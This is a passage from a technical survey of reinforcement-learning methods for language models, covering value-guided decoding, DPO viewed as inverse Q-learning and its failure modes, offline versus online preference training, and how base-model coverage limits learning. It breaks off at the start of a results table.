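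As the number of proposals grows, this approaches the familiar π_ref exp(Q/β). The Q-values are not soft, however, because the Bellman target takes the highest Q-value among the proposed actions in the next state and includes no KL penalty. The resulting policy is therefore optimal only for the current step, given those Q-values. Restricting the maximum to proposed actions also limits overestimation, because the target never uses the Q-value of an action that the language model wouldn't propose.

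The largest reduction in training data came from learning to make a salad in the game Overcooked from recorded play. CQL, a cautious form of Q-learning for fixed datasets, scored 0.32 with 12,000 recorded steps, meaning it never learned to deliver the dish. With the language model's proposals, it scored 1.01 after about 1,000 steps, over 90% fewer. Ordinary CQL reached 1.33 with 24,000 steps, higher than any score reported with proposals, but the runs with proposals stopped at 4,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows that proposals speed up learning, but not which method ends up better. It also counts only recorded steps, not the computation used to generate the proposals.

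If the language model doesn't propose the right action, the Q-function can't choose it, however high its value. The Bellman target for the previous step also leaves that action out, so the error carries back to earlier steps. Suppose each proposal has a 10% chance of being the right action. Five proposals include it 41% of the time, and fifteen include it 79% of the time. Even at a 50% chance per proposal, five proposals per step include the right action at every step of a ten-step task only 73% of the time.

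Proposing more actions can help a weak language model succeed. On household tasks in ALFWorld, the four-billion-parameter Qwen model never succeeded on its own. Guided by a Q-function trained with the seven-billion-parameter model, it succeeded 27% of the time with five proposals and 62% with fifteen. For stronger models, success usually peaked at five or ten proposals and then fell. Yan and colleagues suggest that longer lists include actions missing from the Q-function's training data, so its estimates for them are unreliable.

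*QLASS* applies a similar idea to language agents that write a line of reasoning before each action. It arranges the agent's attempts in a tree, uses the Bellman equation to pass the final rewards back through the branches, and trains a network on the resulting Q-values. To save computation, it branches only in the first few steps and stops expanding branches that have received no reward.

### PriorZero: letting the proposer learn

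A frozen proposer can't learn from the task. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, address this with a system that also learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Before each move, the system searches through possible sequences of actions inside the world model. At the start of the search, it averages two sets of action probabilities:

P(a) = 0.5 π_world(a) + 0.5 π_LM(a)

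Here π_world comes from the world model and π_LM from the language model. The system uses π_world alone deeper in the search, because the imagined states there have no text to give the language model. Because the probabilities are added rather than multiplied, an action with zero probability under the language model still keeps half of its probability under the world model.

In one game, the agent kept walking into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured going north into the closet, but the language model put most of its probability on going west towards the hallway, and averaging the two broke the loop.

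PriorZero also fine-tunes the language model. After every 2,000 updates to the world model, it makes 200 PPO updates to the language model, using advantages from the world model's values. In tests on two text games, a frozen language model helped early on but levelled off below the full system. Fine-tuning from the start was harmful because the values were still mostly noise, and performance collapsed in the harder game. Xiong and colleagues ran each of these failed variants only once.

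PriorZero with a three-billion-parameter language model outscored UniZero, the same kind of system without a language model, on all four text games tested. On 18 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, a version with a seven-billion-parameter language model averaged 0.82, against UniZero's 0.79. On one of those levels, PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero learned nothing useful. The gap on that level is larger than PriorZero's total lead across all 18, so UniZero probably averaged slightly higher on the other 17.

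### A value model that reads other attempts

Errors in the value model limit all these methods, so better value predictions would help more than a better sampling rule. Manvi and colleagues' in-context value learning improves these predictions by giving the value model other graded attempts at the same problem.

The other attempts show the value model what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to go wrong. Giving it only the correct answer helped less, so both matter. Each doubling of the number of attempts cut prediction loss by about 10%, following a power law with an exponent of about −0.16.

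The value model's input must not reveal how the current attempt ends. If it does, the model can output the final reward at every token, and subtracting that prediction from the reward leaves an advantage of zero everywhere. When Manvi and colleagues trained a model with this information, its training loss fell to zero and its estimates were useless. The input can include other attempts because the policy generates them independently of the token being evaluated.

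The benefit of the extra attempts depends on how training uses the values. The large gain described earlier came at λ = 0, where the advantage depends only on the predicted values. At λ = 0.99, where the final reward dominates the advantage, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 16.6% with the extra attempts and 17.3% without them.

Manvi and colleagues used these values to train the policy, not to guide a frozen model. Using them to guide one would be awkward because the value model would need graded attempts at each new problem. If a test could grade those attempts, the system could often just return a correct one. The evidence so far comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The value model also needs a long context and a lot of memory to read up to 32 attempts.

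### What guidance costs and what it saves

Training a policy takes a lot of compute once, but guidance adds compute for every token generated. A one-billion-parameter value model adds about an eighth to the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter base model and about 1.4% to those of a 70-billion-parameter one. Small value models can still help the larger base model. With Llama 3.1 70B, a one-billion-parameter value model raised accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%. With Llama 3 70B, the gain was only about one point, and majority-vote accuracy fell slightly.

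The number of candidates matters as much as the size of the value model. The better-performing version of Q♯ scores one token at a time, so scoring the whole vocabulary would take more than 100,000 passes per step. Zhou and colleagues score only the base model's 20 most likely tokens, which gave similar results in early tests. They fit all 20 into a single pass by letting each candidate attend to the text but not to the other candidates. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also scores only the top candidates. The base model must still finish its pass before the value model can start, which slows the generation of each token.

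Blockwise decoding multiplies the compute needed for generation by the number of blocks sampled. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on computation during generation and trains no value model. It estimates the value term by sampling as the system generates its answer, and uses importance sampling to reduce the delay. It reports consistent gains on reasoning, coding and science benchmarks.

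The base model stays intact, and the developer can weaken or remove the guidance at any time. The developer can also combine rewards at generation time. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering towards helpful and harmless replies also made them longer, so they subtracted a length score to keep the length unchanged, which lowered quality somewhat. A policy trained with PPO or DPO would need retraining for each new balance of rewards.

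A value model can sometimes work with base models other than the one it was trained for. Mudgal and colleagues used their scorer with two other models in the PaLM 2 family without retraining it, and blockwise decoding performed about as well as choosing the best of many complete replies. The scorer also worked on a model already trained with DPO, where it reached a similar trade-off with 8 sampled blocks instead of the 32 used on the original model. Yan and colleagues likewise used one Q-function with five language models from two families.

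Reusing the values with another model carries no guarantee, however, because they describe how the original base model would continue. Suppose the original model succeeds 20% of the time after one token and 60% after another, while a stronger model succeeds 90% and 95% of the time. At a small β, the old values would triple the odds of the second token, but the correct factor for the stronger model is about 1.06. The old values still rank the tokens correctly, but they push the stronger model much further from its own distribution than its success rates justify.

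## How direct preference optimisation compares with Q-learning

DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective as soft Q-learning, but it learns from people's choices between responses instead of numerical rewards. Although DPO has no separate value function and makes no Bellman updates, Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that it still fits a Q-function. Their argument holds when the model can represent any policy and the data covers every response, and later work has examined what happens when those conditions fail.

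### The response as a single action

The original derivation, from 2023, treats writing a whole response as one choice, so there are no intermediate states. The optimal policy is then the posterior derived earlier:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids it by assuming the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

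P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref). In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88. The implicit rewards are then 0.283 and −0.717. Each is 0.717 below the true reward, so the difference between them is still 1, and the preference model uses only this difference.

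Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* also derives the gradient of the DPO loss. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on the update is β times the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite preference. That probability is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training and falls to about 0.05 once the preferred response leads by 3 in implicit reward.

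The weight that direct preference optimisation gives a comparison never reaches zero. If one response wins every comparison in the data, as a correct answer does against a wrong one, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Methods that fit numerical rewards have a fixed target instead. With rewards of 1 and 0, their loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises if the margin grows further.

### The same loss, token by token

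Rafailov and colleagues repeat the derivation in the token-level process, where reward may arrive at any token. Adding up the optimal policy's token advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values, as in ShiQ and TBRM, and leaves

Σ r(s,a) = V(x) + Σ β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

V(x) equals β log Z(x) from the first derivation. Both responses share this term, so it cancels in the preference model and the loss is the same as before.

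The table follows two short responses through this calculation. β is 1, and the only reward is 1 for a good ending.

| Response | Token | Reward | V before | V after | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Preferred | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | end | 0.2 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | end | −0.1 |

The totals are 0.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 1, which is the true difference in reward. The optimal policy puts most of the credit on the first token, where the responses first differ. But the loss depends only on the margin, so it would be just as low if the second tokens carried all the credit. In theory, enough comparisons with other responses remove this ambiguity, because they determine the optimal probability of every complete response, and therefore of every token.

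If two responses begin with the same words, the log-ratios of those words cancel, and the pair gives no direct training signal about the opening. DPO can learn whether an opening was good only from pairs that diverge before the opening ends. In Q-learning, any outcome that follows an opening can change the opening's value.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the implicit reward can represent the preferences produced by any per-token reward. Comparisons of finished responses can't show which tokens received the reward, but the optimal policy depends only on each response's total reward.

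### Why its authors call it inverse Q-learning

Q-learning works out the Q-function from rewards, whereas DPO starts from people's choices and looks for a Q-function whose implied reward would explain them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call DPO a form of inverse Q-learning. B-Coder and its successors fit a Q-function to rewards that a test or a reward model has already supplied.

B-Coder learns by reducing the amount by which its Q-values violate the Bellman equation. In DPO, the model satisfies the equation even before training, because any set of logits is a correct Q-function for some reward. Training only changes which reward the model is optimal for.

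DPO never makes a Bellman backup, an update that moves information about later rewards to earlier states. Wang and colleagues, who developed OREO, describe DPO as a relaxed version of the soft Bellman equation that applies to whole responses instead of every token. They say its two main weaknesses for reasoning are that it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens and that it needs paired data. CoPG, the value-based method closest to DPO, also compares two responses but fits the difference in their numerical rewards.

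### Token-level credit and beam search

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested several consequences of their theory on the TL;DR summarisation task, using Pythia 2.8B, a small model from 2023. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

"From r to Q*" tested whether DPO assigns credit to single tokens by introducing two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The salary was changed from 38,000 to 250,000, and the entry-level position became a management position. The model's implicit rewards changed at the incorrect words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This was a qualitative check on selected examples.

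Later checks have been less favourable. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of responses in which DPO gave nearly uniform rewards to all tokens, marking down several wrong ones but missing subtler differences. This is also a single example, chosen to illustrate a competing method. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards during training and found that the top fifth of tokens by importance at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. The token-level credit a developer reads from a DPO model may therefore depend on when training stopped.

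The second test concerned search. A system that searches for good text usually needs a value function to score unfinished responses. Suppose it looks for the next K tokens that maximise the rewards so far, plus β log π_ref for each token, plus the value of the state they lead to. Substituting the Bellman equation turns this total into

V(x) + β Σ log π\*(a|s)

V(x) is fixed by the prompt, so searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy gives the same result as value-guided search. If DPO has found that policy, ordinary beam search is enough and no value model is needed.

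Using five beams instead of one raised win rates against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a stronger search finds text that exploits errors in the learned reward.

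The improvement from beam search is weak evidence that DPO learned a good Q-function, since beam search also helped CodeRL, which had none. The longer summaries are puzzling, because a search for the most probable text should favour short answers. Perhaps the search software adjusted its scores for length.

The theory also connects DPO with methods that keep the base model frozen. Some of these methods, from 2023 and 2024, steer a large model by multiplying its token probabilities by a power of π/π_ref, where π is a small aligned model and π_ref is the same model before alignment. The logarithm of that ratio is an advantage divided by β, so the small model acts as a critic for the large one.

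### Why preferred answers become less likely

DPO often makes preferred responses less likely while making rejected ones less likely still. Rafailov and colleagues explain this by averaging the implicit reward over text from the reference policy:

E[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right side is zero if the policy hasn't changed and negative otherwise. Developers commonly fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the resulting reference policy generates text distributed like those responses, their average implicit reward has to fall. It fell in the experiment, but when the team skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

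Any departure from the reference lowers the average implicit reward, whether the policy gets better or worse, so the predicted fall is little evidence of harm. In the example with two responses, the average at the optimum is −0.217, although the better response has become more likely.

In practice, the probability of preferred responses can fall by a very large factor. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured this with Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 11.90, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 26.35, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85. The fall also tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it in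 each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under the paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposals, including pairs whose two responses are too similar, the effect of earlier fine-tuning and limited model capacity. Another is the squeezing effect, in which the softmax moves probability away from rejected text and towards whatever is already most likely. The paper adds that DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and losing probability on them is harmful.

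Adding a supervised loss on preferred responses can keep them from becoming less likely, but the model may still lose accuracy on other tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on questions about company filings, with log-probabilities averaged over the length of each response. The likelihood of preferred responses stayed about level, and more than 96% of the margin between preferred and rejected responses came from making rejected ones less likely. Yuan also tested two tasks that were not in the preference data. Across eight runs, accuracy at extracting facts hardly changed, but accuracy at choosing one of five routing labels fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan ran no control without the supervised loss, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

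### Responses outside the pairs

DPO's formula is exact under conditions that real training doesn't meet. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the closed-form solution comes from optimising over all possible policies. People's choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons must cover every response the policy might give.

The last condition matters because the DPO loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data compares only two of them.

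| Response | Before training | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.400 | 0.727 | 0.040 |
| Rejected | 0.400 | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| Never compared | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.956 |

In both results the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same. But in the second result, the model nearly always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.39, compared with 0.31 in the first result. PPO would sample the third response, score it with the reward model and apply the KL penalty to it. With DPO, the probability of that response depends on how the network generalises.

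This also qualifies Lambert's description of β as explicitly setting the KL distance in DPO. β does so at the exact optimum with full coverage, but otherwise the same β and loss allow very different distances, as the table shows.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need broader data coverage than online ones, because without it they can't keep the policy near the reference. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) improves the bound on how much data DPO needs by measuring coverage for each state and action. For text, though, this measure can still grow exponentially with length, as it can in TBRM's guarantee.

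### When the model can't represent the right policy

Even with full coverage, DPO can go wrong if the model is too limited to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those its policies can express, that best matches the observed preferences, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if some setting of the model expresses the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which responses the dataset compares most often.

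Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy starts uniform and has one adjustable number, θ, which gives the responses weights of e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It therefore can't make A more likely without making B less likely. The table shows the results for β = 5 with unlimited preference data.

| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
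| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Direct maximisation of the KL-regularised reward | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.04 |

When most pairs compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But the model can represent this only by lowering the probability of B, the best response, so the average reward falls below its starting level. All three responses start with a probability of one third, so poor coverage by the base model is not the cause. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model avoids the problem because it weights responses by how often the policy produces them rather than how often people compared them.

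A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and the general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference. Real language models have billions of parameters, but this is still far fewer than the number of possible texts. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not alter the best policy the model can represent.

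Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's improvement over DPO is consistent with the theory, but it may simply come from less overfitting, because the free numbers let training fit a preference pair without changing the policy.

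*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage training, in which a developer first trains a reward model and then optimises a policy against it. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the better method depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited.

| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too limited |
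|---|---|---|
| Policy adequate | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy too limited | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win |

They argue that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model because it has to learn a Q-function. A reward model has to learn only how good a finished response is, whereas a DPO policy has to learn Q for every token, which depends on both the reward and how the base model would continue. A simple reward can have a complicated Q-function, so DPO may need a larger model and more data to learn from the same preferences.

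Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token responses. If only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n with n preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. The practical advantage may be modest, since they cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in a real reward model. With 4,096 features and 5% of them relevant, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many pairs as the reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The faster rate also requires an estimator that is hard to compute, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee. That guarantee is no better than DPO's at the dataset sizes where the paper proves a lower limit on DPO's error.

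Experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, matched the table. Two-stage training outperformed online DPO when the team froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO was better when they restricted the reward model instead. With fewer preference pairs, a separate reward model also learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

### Offline and online preference training

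Standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. The online version samples new responses from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model or a test, and applies the same loss to the new pairs. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

Swamy and colleagues begin with a theorem that offline and online training should give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solution. Sampling creates no new information about what people prefer, so a reward model trained on the same pairs can't contain more of that information than the pairs do.

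On TL;DR with Pythia models, online DPO had clearly higher win rates than offline DPO, although both used the same loss, starting model and number of gradient steps. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human feedback.

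Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the gap doesn't seem to come from redundant extra data making optimisation easier. Differences in regularisation can't explain the whole gap either, because both versions used the same regulariser. They favour the view that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model learns a simple rule from the data and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that rule. In support of this view, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

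Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one version of this explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is poor because the model must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a graph exactly once. Although the model never generated a valid route, its implicit reward picked the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

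They argue that this happens because implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact tokens. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal features, so raising the score of one response also tends to raise the score of a paraphrase. Raising an implicit reward means making particular words more probable, which may not change the paraphrase's reward or may even lower it. In tests with six language models, implicit rewards were less accurate than ordinary reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but equally or more accurate when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had earlier recommended an explicit reward model for iterative DPO because it generalised better.

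The Hamiltonian experiment also shows that a model can do well on DPO's objective without becoming a useful policy, because it can rank nearly every pair correctly and still give good answers almost no probability.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, provide the most direct comparison of DPO with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an answer checker, and separately on chat prompts with a reward model. The first two columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two give scores assigned by GPT-4 on chat benchmarks.

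| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, and offline DPO was well behind both. On mathematics, DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 even when the sampling model was updated only every 100 steps. The offline pairs also came from the model's own responses, but these were written before training began. So in this experiment, offline DPO did worse mainly because its data was stale, not because of its loss function.

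*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. As the policy improves, its samples cover good responses better, which makes the next update more informative. The guarantee holds only if each batch exceeds a size that depends on the initial coverage.

### The case for offline DPO

Online training loses much of DPO's appeal because it needs a reward model or a test, as well as hardware that generates responses throughout training. Offline DPO needs neither. Lambert points out that developers can also halve its peak memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance. He judges DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning but thinks data quality often matters far more than the algorithm.

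*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) supports him on variants of DPO. It compared 20 of them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original DPO. Changes to the loss made a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size. However, five runs are too few to rule out moderate gains. The best variant led by 4.1 points, but this was not significant under the paper's strict test, which corrected for the number of comparisons.

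The case for offline training is strongest when sampling is resource-intensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train research agents, whose attempts at a task involve long series of web searches. A fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, another language model scores them, and the two best and two worst attempts form four pairs. Filtering left about 21,000 pairs, and training on them required no further interaction.

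Other researchers accept that online DPO works better and try to bring its benefits to fixed data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that an explicit preference model was more accurate than DPO's implicit one, and its offline method first fits an explicit model to the original pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that offline methods remain worth exploring, especially those that go beyond the original DPO loss.

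DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier work by Rafailov and others found the same pattern as in reinforcement learning, where true quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference. In DPO this could happen within the first pass over the data.

### The methods side by side

The table groups the value-based methods by how they use the base model. "Scores" means numerical rewards from a test or a reward model.

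| | DPO | PPO and GRPO | B-Coder and Q-SFT | KLQ, DQO and OREO | ShiQ and TBRM | Q♯ and controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Preference pairs | Scores | Scores | Scores | Scores | Scores |
| Off-policy data | Yes, if the pairs cover good answers | Only slightly old samples | Yes | DQO and OREO; untested for KLQ | Yes, with good coverage | Mostly the base model's own continuations |
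| Fresh sampling in training | None, unless online | Every round | None | KLQ only | TBRM in its main tests | Some, from the base or guided model |
| Models in memory | Policy and reference (can be precomputed) | Policy and usually a reference; PPO adds a critic | B-Coder adds a value network; Q-SFT needs two full models to generate | Policy, reference and a value head or critic | Policy and reference | Value model; base model added to generate |
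| Token-level credit | Implicit and unreliable | PPO uses its critic; GRPO treats tokens alike | From Bellman targets | From the critic, depending on λ | Little with a single final reward | From predicted values |
| Role of the base model | Start and reference | Start and usually reference | Start; Q-SFT also uses a fine-tuned copy as a prior | Start and reference | Start and reference | Frozen source of text |
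| Main failure | Probability moves to unjudged answers | Policy exploits the reward model | Q-values reflect likelihood more than reward | Inaccurate critic | Poor estimate of the prompt's value | Errors in the value model |

A reward model, where a method needs one, takes further memory unless the developer scores all responses in advance.

If the only feedback is a fixed set of human comparisons, DPO is the natural choice, because the value-based methods would first need a reward model to turn the comparisons into scores. If a developer has a reward model and can sample from the policy regularly, online or semi-online DPO is likely to do better than offline DPO. PPO becomes more attractive if the reward model is good but the policy is small or mostly frozen, because the policy DPO learns then depends most on which pairs are in the dataset.

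For mathematics and code with automatic tests, GRPO and online DPO are reasonable defaults. TBRM did slightly better than GRPO in its developers' tests but was unstable with some base models, and KLQ only matched PPO.

Value-based methods have their clearest advantage over DPO when the data is fixed and each response has a score. DQO and OREO don't need paired responses, and both beat offline DPO on mathematics, but the results don't show that either would beat online DPO. ShiQ is worth considering when rewards arrive during a conversation, though the evidence comes from small tests.

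A frozen base model with a separate value model suits a developer who can't change the base model's weights or wants to adjust the strength of the guidance later. For a system that will answer many requests, training the policy usually takes less compute over time.

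## What happens when the base model rarely produces good answers

KL-regularised training multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. If a good answer is rare under the base model, the optimal policy may still rarely give it, or training may never discover that it is good.

### An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026. Correct answers then have a total weight of 2.20 and wrong answers a total weight of 1.00, so the optimal policy solves the problem 2.20/3.20 = 69% of the time.

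When a base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a prompt correctly, it takes 10,000 attempts on average to produce a correct answer that training can learn from. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that every reward was zero. GRPO makes no update from a group of failures, and a value function trained on the same attempts learns to predict zero everywhere. Even one success in 1,000 attempts gives a poor estimate. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the formula V = β log E[exp(R/β)] would give the prompt a soft value of 0.31, when the true value is 0.12.

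The table shows the effect of changing β.

| β | Success rate of the optimal policy | Increase over the base model | KL-regularised return lost if training finds no correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 146 times | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6,878 times | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 10,000 times | 0.54 |

At β = 0.2, a learner that never finds the answer loses almost nothing, because the optimal policy would rarely give that answer anyway. At β = 0.05, it loses more than half of the maximum reward. Finding the answer takes 10,000 attempts in both cases.

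Theorists measure coverage in two main ways. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability and the base model's:

C_cov = max π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

where the maximum is over all prompts and responses. This is the third column of the table, and it depends on β. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use the number of attempts needed to produce a best possible response, averaged over prompts:

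C_base = E[1/π_ref(best responses|x)]

This is 10,000 in the example, whatever β is. A smaller number means better coverage in both cases. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. For example, if the base model solves each of 99 problems in half its attempts and one more problem once in 10,000 attempts, C_base is 102.

### How coverage limits learning

Foster and colleagues separately count how many reward queries a learner makes and how many responses it samples. They study policies of the form π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β), where φ is a fixed list of d features and training adjusts only θ. Earlier work showed that online DPO with an added exploration bonus needs only about d²/ε² reward queries to get within ε of the best return, even with poor coverage, but nobody knows how to compute that method's updates efficiently.

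Foster and colleagues show that sampling can't escape the coverage problem in the same way. Unless a learner scores a sizeable share of all possible responses, the number it must sample is at least of the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward. C_cov never exceeds the second term, so coverage sets the limit. The proof hides one good response among many. A learner can search for the right θ, which takes time exponential in d, or keep sampling from the base model until the response turns up. The formal theorem is weaker than this summary because it halves the exponent. At β = 0.1 it guarantees a cost of only about 148 samples, up to a constant, and not the 6,878 in the table.

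The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to this limit. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model but obtains rewards only when a pair's features differ in a direction it hasn't covered yet. It then fits a reward model, discards that model's predictions in uncovered directions, and generates text by rejection sampling, drawing responses from the base model and keeping those with high predicted reward more often. It needs only a modest number of rewards, but the number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov.

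Even with good coverage, the policy that SpannerSampling learns can need about C_cov base-model samples for every answer, or several thousand in the example. Putting the knowledge into the weights would take less computation per answer. However, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only with policies of the same form as the one being trained can both use few reward evaluations and run fast, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C_cov.

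Another result gives the strongest theoretical support for value-based methods on hard problems. If the optimal soft Q-function is linear in known features and the learner can restart from any partial answer, the resources needed for learning depend on how well the base model covers individual tokens. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.63 under the base model. The optimal policy needs to raise each token's probability by a factor of at most 1.6. Restarting from a partial text is easy for a language model, but linearity is a strong assumption. It allows the learner to use rewards on other texts to identify promising partial answers, which a real Q-function learns to do only imperfectly.

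### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

These results concern what training could do in principle, but a dispute began in 2025 over what it does in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should score higher at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows.

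The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with GRPO on competition mathematics, without a KL penalty.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
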